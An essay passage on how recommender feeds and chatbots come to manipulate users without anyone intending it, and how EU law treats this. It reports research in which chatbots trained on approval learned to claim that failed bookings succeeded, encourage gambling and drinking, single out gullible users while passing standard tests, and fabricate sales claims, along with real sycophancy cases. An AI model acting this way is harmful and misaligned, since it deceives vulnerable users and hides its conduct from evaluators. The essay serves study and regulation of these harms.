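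These results come from theory and simulation, and resistance may be harder in real life than in the model. The model assumes that people are drawn back to their original opinions at least as strongly as towards their friends' opinions. To resist, a user must also remember what she used to think and still want to think it, so Bob has no reason to click less once he believes the conspiracy theories.

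### Which changes are harmful?

A good teacher changes what students want, and a friend who introduces someone to opera changes what that person wants. A rule against changing people's preferences would forbid both. It is hard to say how the teacher and the friend differ from the system that converts Bob.

The person's own answer depends on when she is asked. If we treat clicks as a measure of what the viewer in the example likes, her original self prefers ten showings of A to ten of B, by 6.0 clicks to 5.0. Her later self, who clicks on B nine times in ten, prefers B by 9.0 to 6.0. These numbers would be the same whether B was opera or online slot machines. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, their own example, by noting that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

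If we judge a system by what people want after it has changed them, we will approve of any manipulation that succeeds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant learns that she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start.

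Relying on a person's original preferences has the opposite fault. If a man begins therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses, a chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations.

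The natural preference shift has its own weakness, because a random feed reflects whatever people have uploaded and so isn't neutral. A library full of dieting videos would push viewers towards dieting even if no algorithm ranked them.

It may be more useful to ask how the change came about. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, and they point out that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. Education at its best gives students reasons they can examine and later reject, while a feed that makes someone fonder of something by showing it repeatedly when she is tired gives her no such reasons.

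This test isn't perfect either. Small children learn to read long before they can judge the reasons for it, and people acquire many harmless tastes through repetition. But we can decide whether a system has exploited someone without a complete theory of good and bad preferences, by judging whether the change worked through a vulnerability and left the person worse off. If a man didn't want to become a gambler and now wishes he weren't one, he saw the change as harmful both before and after it happened. It is harder to judge cases like Alice's, where the person was changed so thoroughly that they no longer mind.

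## Chatbots and writing models trained on approval or sales

The assistant that soothed Alice into eating badly was imaginary, but companies do train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers. Because a chatbot writes each reply itself, it can tailor flattery or falsehoods to one person, while a feed can only choose from existing material.

### How a rating changes the next reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. Engineers first train it on examples of good responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the response, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other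 things, whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

People can't rate every response that this training requires. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, explain that companies therefore commonly train a preference model, a second model that predicts what people would prefer. In a standard version, raters compare two replies, A and B, and the preference model gives each a score r so that

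P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at his sister. Reply A tells him that she provoked him, and reply B suggests that he apologise. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, A's score will be about 0.405 higher than B's.

Engineers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the highest-scoring policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.405/β). If the model used to give reply A one time in ten, and β is 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1. More than six times in seven, the model now tells the man that his sister provoked him, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred reply B.

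A reply can get a good rating by helping the user or merely by pleasing him. The man rates the reply seconds after reading it, when he knows how it made him feel but not whether it will help him make peace with his sister. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that people like to have their biases confirmed and often can't see what a chatbot has done on their behalf. Training on such ratings can encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

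Companies have traditionally paid people to rate replies, but they can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. These ratings cost nothing and reflect what keeps customers happy. The extra risk is that a model can learn what pleases a particular kind of person, because it has a good deal of information about the user from the conversation and sometimes from stored notes about earlier ones. It usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general.

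### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what training a language model on user approval could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. An Anthropic model wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings. A separate copy of the Llama model played the users, although in one setting an OpenAI model gave the ratings.

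After each exchange, a simulated user rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, let it talk to more users and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
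| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gamble, drink or steal | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | A request for a flight, hotel, event or restaurant, which the booking software fails to complete | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
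| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every conversation outside the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever and assured her she was only borrowing against future winnings.

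In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the software had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. A false confirmation earned a good rating because the user would discover the truth only later, perhaps at the airport. This weakness comes from the situation, like that of Locke's captain, and not from addiction or despair, so a clever and well-rested customer would share it.

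The researchers found the same pattern when they trained three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model. Nobody had told any of these models to lie or to encourage addiction. In Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's games, the agent was rewarded for steering people towards a mistake or a groundless preference, whereas these models were rewarded for gaining approval and learned harmful ways to get it.

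### Singling out two users in a hundred

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That is unlikely among people who talk to a therapist, many of whom would thank a chatbot for helping them resist a drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and to give the others sound advice.

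Each user came with a short profile. Those who rewarded harmful replies had traits that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent. A simple calculation shows why such clues matter. Suppose encouragement earns one point from an exploitable user and costs one point with anyone else, while a neutral reply earns nothing. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, encouraging a user pays only if the available clues are more than

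98 / 2 = 49

times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. A vague hint wouldn't be enough, but a note that someone follows the chatbot's suggestions without question might be.

A chatbot can learn to identify exploitable users from a clue that doesn't describe a weakness. In a follow-up test, half the users were exploitable, and the two groups' profiles differed only in whether their favourite colour was red or blue. The chatbot learned that only users who liked red would reward encouragement. It learned this faster than it had learned to use gullibility as a clue, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible.

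In another test, exploitable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It often misidentified them, but it still behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users, compared with 20 per cent for the others. A chatbot can apparently find susceptible users without being given a profile of them, much as a betting site's model can find addicted customers without data that labels them as addicted.

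The researchers' safeguards helped only partly, and some led the chatbot to replace open lies with subtler steering. Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The version that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training, presumably because the tests contained nothing resembling an exploitable user.

The team also asked a version trained with 10 per cent exploitable users to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it proposed to manipulate people for their own benefit. These explanations may not reveal intent, because a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. The training could have changed the replies first and taught the model to write excuses to go with them.

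### Would real users reward this?

The experiment depends on how its simulated users behave, much of which the researchers chose. They made the booking software fail every time. In the advice setting, users who made the risky choice had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They wanted to show that exploitative behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

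The ratings were also less noisy than real ones. Each simulated user gave a score every time, and the researchers trained only on the extremes. Real people rate replies when they feel like it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the reply. A company would also combine user ratings with other reward signals, such as accuracy and safety, while simulated approval was the only reward in this study.

But the experiment is harder to dismiss because the chatbot needed only a few users to reward harmful advice, as long as they did so consistently and differed from other users in some detectable way. Even if most people don't reward such advice, it seems likely that a large chatbot has some users who do and who fit that description, although a simulation can't show how many.

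Some evidence also comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which human raters judged a model's answers to factual and programming questions. Training on human feedback taught the model to mislead the raters into approving wrong answers, though the stakes were lower than in therapy.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

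In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. By the company's own account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of users and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially believed that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said user ratings could favour agreeable replies.

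Suppose an honest reply scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and each of two changes adds 0.15 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores 0.05 higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores 0.10 higher with both. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would therefore have missed the problem.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its account doesn't describe a version trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from the rest of the update.

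The new version generally did well in the company's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The company gave the evaluations and the A/B test more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

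The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and score better on a test that counts those ratings. The shop's test of its scarcity message had the same limitation, since its data recorded purchases but not whether customers regretted them.

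OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company later called the launch "the wrong call". It evidently hadn't set out to build a model that flattered users, but it had released the update after some of its own experts had noticed something odd.

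OpenAI also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Some of these people are in crisis. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that high-profile incidents have linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These incidents don't show how often such harm occurs or what the person would have done without the chatbot. The links also concern sycophantic chatbots in general, so they can't be attributed to an update that was available for only a few days.

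### Why people approve of bad advice

The users in OpenAI's A/B test might have liked the new model for reasons other than its flattery. Cheng and colleagues directly tested whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side and how its advice affects them.

In one study, 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, were on average 49 per cent more likely than people to endorse what a user had done or planned to do. When users described something harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position.

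The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. This comparison may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers picked only posts with that verdict, so the human rate of approval was zero by design. A fair-minded reader would probably disagree with the forum now and then, but is unlikely to do so half the time.

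All 11 models were available by the autumn of 2025, and companies have released newer ones since. Chatbots in use in late 2026 may be more or less sycophantic than the 11 tested.

The experiments on people should stay relevant for longer, because they test how people respond to flattery, whichever model it comes from. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, and half got one that didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship.

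Some of these people may have been in the right, since nobody heard the other side. But each person was randomly assigned a chatbot, so the two groups should have been equally blameless on average. The difference in their opinions came from the chatbot, not from the facts of their quarrels.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a single reply. The effects were larger, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about imagined ones. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. It also did not matter whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI system.

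People still preferred the sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures for two of the experiments. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. That could explain both results, since advice that leaves out the sister's point of view is more comfortable for her brother to read and gives him less reason to apologise.

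The title refers to dependence, but the study measured only what people said they would do after one encounter. It would take months to find out whether they would come back every night or stop asking their friends. The weakness involved is the common wish to hear that one was right. The effects held across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, so the study does show that a company training on ordinary people's ratings of advice would get a signal in favour of flattery.

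Users can't correct the training signal if they don't notice the flattery. In an experiment with 150 people, reported in *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) found that participants flagged sycophancy as manipulative only 4 per cent of the time, yet followed the recommendations that came with it 77 per cent of the time.

### What users of Claude rated highly

Experiments with a prepared chatbot can't show how often people get into trouble with a real one. Sharma and colleagues looked for such trouble in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarise them in groups.

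They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single conversation rarely shows whether this has happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. A conversation in which Claude confirms a delusion has severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, whether or not the person believes it.

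About one conversation in 1,300 reached that level, which would be about 76,000 of every 100 million daily conversations. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

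When Claude's replies risked distorting reality, they usually did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, people described ordinary events, such as technical faults and coincidences, as proof that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most users in such conversations asked for confirmation and used each one to support a larger claim.

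About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations with disempowering potential. This may be because the chatbot gives worse answers to people in crisis, but they also more often ask it to judge their lives, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

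Some of the rated conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. Conversations in which people regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", got clearly worse ratings than average. Those in which people had adopted a false belief with Claude's help got better ratings than average. Users seem to give lower ratings when they have noticed the harm. But someone who now believes that his neighbours are spying on him is grateful to the chatbot that took him seriously, so training on his thumbs-up would reward the reply that misled him.

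These are correlations, and they could have other explanations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. People who come looking for agreement may also give higher ratings. The researchers couldn't observe how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments add.

The study also doesn't show that Anthropic's training made Claude behave this way. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the company's preference models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore neither favoured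 disempowering replies, as users apparently did, nor steered Claude away from them.

In the rated conversations, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. New versions of Claude had appeared shortly before. But users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the researchers couldn't tell which mattered most.

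### When the audience buys or votes

A shop could train a language model on sales instead of approval, and a political campaign could train one on votes. Upworthy's headline tests needed editors to supply the alternatives, but such a model can write them itself, learn from the winner and write new ones.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for American candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task started with a real text, such as a product description, and instructions to stick to the facts.

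A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the one most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. Another language model checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other texts for disinformation. The table shows the results for text feedback.

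| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

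Deception increased in five of the six rows. Populist language also increased in the campaign statements, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. In one sales pitch, the trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths to 80 from "at least 78".

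The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 14 per cent rise gained 5.9 points in sales, and the one that gained 6.3 points raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

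Some of the changes are also tiny in absolute terms. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent amounts to about three more misleading pitches. They ran the checks three times and averaged the results, but repeating a check doesn't show whether a second round of training would have produced the same increase. Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to 49, is harder to attribute to chance.

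The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product description, so they couldn't tell that the silicone was made up, just as the users couldn't tell that their flights hadn't been booked. Real shoppers can read reviews and return products, and a shop that trained its model on sales minus returns would penalize some false claims.

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. When participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so what the model had learned from simulated customers also worked on real ones. The test didn't show that the false claims caused this preference. Training made Qwen's sales pitches more misleading but barely more successful. It made Llama's social media posts more popular while reducing the disinformation in them, so a model can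 evidently learn to win an audience without deceiving it more.

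## Who is responsible when nobody intended the exploitation

A company whose feed exploits people can sometimes truthfully say that nobody intended it to. The strength of that defense depends on the accusation. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can manipulate a person without intending to, and laws differ in how much weight they give to intention, knowledge and effect.

### The case for requiring an intention

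Calling someone manipulative usually means accusing them of aiming at something. A man who sulks so that his wife will cancel a trip manipulates her. If he is simply miserable and she cancels out of pity, he doesn't, even though she makes the same decision for the same reason. Rain can also keep her at home, but people don't call that manipulation.

Applied to software, the argument is that nobody manipulated anyone, because manipulation requires an intention to steer someone by improper means. The software has no intentions, at least not in the way the sulking man does, and its engineers intended to increase minutes watched, not to wear down tired people. On this view, calling an algorithm manipulative is a figure of speech.

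Suppose two companies run identical video feeds. Both have learned to string short clips together after midnight because this keeps exhausted people watching. At the first company, nobody has looked into why late sessions last so long. At the second, an analyst has explained the reason to the managers, who left the feed running.

If manipulation requires an intention, the first company hasn't manipulated anyone. The second is harder to judge. Its managers don't want anyone to lose sleep, and would happily take the same minutes from people who were wide awake. But they know the minutes come from tired people and have decided to keep them. Philosophers distinguish what a person intends from what she merely foresees, yet in English criminal law a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain. The managers could therefore be judged either to intend the lost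 sleep or only to foresee it.

### Hidden influence and indifferent influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Manipulation can cost people money, but the researchers consider the deeper harm to be the damage to people's autonomy, their ability to decide for themselves.

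Both midnight feeds seem to fit most of this definition, since viewers don't know that the clips suit their exhaustion, and the feeds gain from that weakness. It is less clear that the first company's feed involves "targeting", because only the software has picked out the tired viewers. Both feeds manipulate people if selecting whoever responds counts as targeting, but only the second does if targeting requires someone who knows what the target is.

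The definition also makes secrecy essential. Suppose the second company displayed a notice at midnight saying that it shows shorter clips at that hour because tired people watch more of them. Its influence would no longer be hidden, but many viewers would be too tired to act on the information. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects more generally that manipulation is sometimes open. He thinks manipulators are all careless about reasons. They choose a method because it works, not because it helps the other person see the reasons for or against a decision.

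Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested laziness, but a manipulator can be clever and plan every step. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, but they didn't choose the story to inform anyone either. His view doesn't cover pure accidents, such as the miserable husband's effect on his wife. Another of his short essays, Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, covers only non-accidental influence and mentions recommender systems and generative AI.

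On this account, both feeds manipulate their viewers, whatever the managers know. The companies aim to increase viewing time, and the feeds select each clip regardless of whether it gives anyone a good reason to stay awake.

This account fits software that learns by trial and error better than the argument from intention does, but it also covers much harmless software. The keen cook's feed chose her recipes by predicted viewing too, and she is happy with it. Klenk could accept that she is being manipulated and add that manipulation isn't always harmful. But a regulator who showed that a feed was manipulative in his sense would still have to find out whether it had exploited anyone.

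### Manipulation by machines

Pepp and her co-authors consider the view that manipulation needs no intention. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Cardiff University's summary of their paper "Manipulative Machines", tests this view with the example of a man called Daniel. Something another person does suddenly floods him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The other person has changed Daniel's desires in a way that bypassed his rational decision-making, yet it seems wrong to say that this person manipulated him.

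The example is a problem for anyone who defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Pepp and her co-authors think we could either revise the definition so that it includes the algorithms but excludes Daniel's case, or admit that we don't really know what we mean when we call a machine manipulative. They are optimistic about revising the definition.

One relevant difference is that the person who upset Daniel would have done the same thing whatever its effect on him, whereas a feed that has learned to keep tired people watching repeats what worked. It shows them short clips because earlier ones kept them watching, and it would stop if they no longer did. This is true of both midnight feeds, so a definition based on this difference would cover both.

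*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, describes four aspects of manipulation rather than a single defining feature: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. These can be present in different combinations.

To find incentives, the four researchers suggest drawing a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. For the midnight feeds, part of it would be

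recommendation → viewer's tiredness → minutes watched.

If a system is rewarded for minutes watched, it can gain by tiring the viewer, since each clip keeps her up later and weakens her resolve to stop. This incentive disappears if the clips don't affect her tiredness or if her tiredness doesn't affect the reward. The researchers note that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, but one that can influence them easily often will.

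*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition of intent that doesn't require a mind. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The simulated recommender that first showed left-wing users right-wing articles, and switched once they had become more partisan, would probably qualify, but software that only keeps the winner of the last A/B test might not.

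Hidden influence is on average more manipulative, so covertness is useful evidence of manipulation, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warns that relying on it can backfire. The notice at midnight is an example.

| Account | Makers did not know | Makers were told and left it running |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation requires an intention | Not manipulation | Depends on whether accepting a foreseen result counts |
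| Susser and colleagues | Depends on whether software can target | Manipulation, while viewers remain unaware |
| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Pepp and co-authors | Probably manipulation | Probably manipulation |
| *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* | Incentive, covertness and harm; intent only if the system plans | The same, plus managers who know |

Calling a feed manipulative doesn't settle who is to blame. Unlike the second company's managers, the first company's can plead ignorance, even if both feeds manipulate people. But ignorance excuses only someone who had no duty to find out. The first company had the log of every late session and the staff to analyse it. If it had a duty to analyse the log, it is at fault for not doing so, which is a lesser charge than manipulation but much easier to prove.

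### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative practice since February 2025, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b). Both bans apply to systems with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company wanted the distortion. According to the preamble, the company also need not have intended significant harm, provided the harm results from the practice. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

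Point (a) applies only if all of its conditions hold. A company must put the system on the market, put it into service or use it, which both midnight companies do. The system must use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

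The word "purposefully" could exempt the first company from the ban. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, proposed judging purpose by the system's incentives, intent and covertness. The ban would then cover a system that systematically manipulates people to bring about an outcome, whatever its makers intended, but not one that manipulates people only by chance.

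The European Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines of February 2025. They cover techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for instance from its training data or by gaming human feedback. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned them by gaming feedback. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can decide what "purposefully" means.

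The condition about harm will probably protect more companies than the one about purpose. One lost night of sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. The preamble says harm may build up over time, so a year of lost nights might count, but someone would have to show that the feed caused them. The preamble also says it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The first company would struggle to use this argument because its own ranking system caused the distortion.

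Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", even if they use no manipulative technique. The law gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. Again, the system must have the objective or effect of distorting behaviour, and it must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A feed that profits from a fourteen-year-old's inexperience could fall under this ban.

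Many of the people in earlier sections don't fit these categories. The exhausted viewer is neither disabled nor poor. Under the guidelines, a temporary situation such as unemployment or heavy debt can count, but loneliness does not because anyone can experience it. Exploiting lonely people could still break the rule in point (a), but only if the system used one of the listed techniques.

### A duty to look for harm

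The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, deals with ignorance more directly. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to identify and assess "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A platform can therefore break Article 34 by never examining why its late sessions last so long. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

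The British gambling judgment creates the opposite incentive, giving a bookmaker no reason to find out which of its customers are ill.

The Commission began using these articles against addictive design in 2026.

| Date | Service | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding of a breach |
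| 17 February | Shein | Points and similar rewards for activity | Formal proceedings opened |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features as in TikTok's February case | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach |

Isola (2026) reports the case against the online shop Shein in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*. She notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She thinks it describes a whole service, in which algorithms select what will hold a particular user's attention and features such as autoplay remove every occasion to stop.

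The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that Meta did not consider how autoplay, endless scrolling and personalised recommendations contribute to compulsive use, which resembles the first midnight company. It also says that Meta disregarded available information about the time minors spent on its apps at night, which resembles the second. Either failure would breach the legal duty to assess risk, so the Commission doesn't have to decide which description fits better.

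The November case comes closest to unprogrammed exploitation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission found that the system gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something, so the "not interested" button may not do enough.

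The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, and test its algorithm regularly. Without that signal, tired viewers might still watch for longer, but their extra minutes would no longer lead the system to show them more of the same. Regular testing would make it harder for TikTok not to know what its system had learned.

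TikTok rejected the November findings, telling Reuters that they were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. All three findings are still preliminary in December 2026, so no platform has yet had to pay a fine or change its design because of them. A company can inspect the Commission's file and reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

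The Commission may also lose in court. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that a law must be clear enough for companies to know in advance what it requires. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention autoplay, endless scrolling or ranking by engagement, so Meta can say it could not have deduced from them that autoplay must be off by default. Morgan agrees that the harm is real. But the Commission can publish guidelines on particular risks, and it has not done so for addictive design.

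Morgan also doubts that a decision will come soon. The Commission took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings to a final decision in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide TikTok's February case in July 2027, Meta's in December 2027 and the rabbit-hole case in April 2028, and appeals could add years. He therefore sees the findings mainly as a way to press the companies to redesign their apps voluntarily.

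### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it would name some addictive features. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a breach of its rules on addictive design would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that the feature was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. The company's intention would not matter either, so both midnight companies would be treated the same.

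The rules for adults are fairly mild. Companies would have to let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling and persistent prompts, but they could comply even if their feeds went on exploiting everyone who left the features on. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an "off" switch hidden in the settings places all the responsibility on the user. Her group wants addictive features to be off until a user explicitly agrees to them. The exhausted viewer is a good argument for that change, since she is unlikely to search a settings menu at one in the morning.

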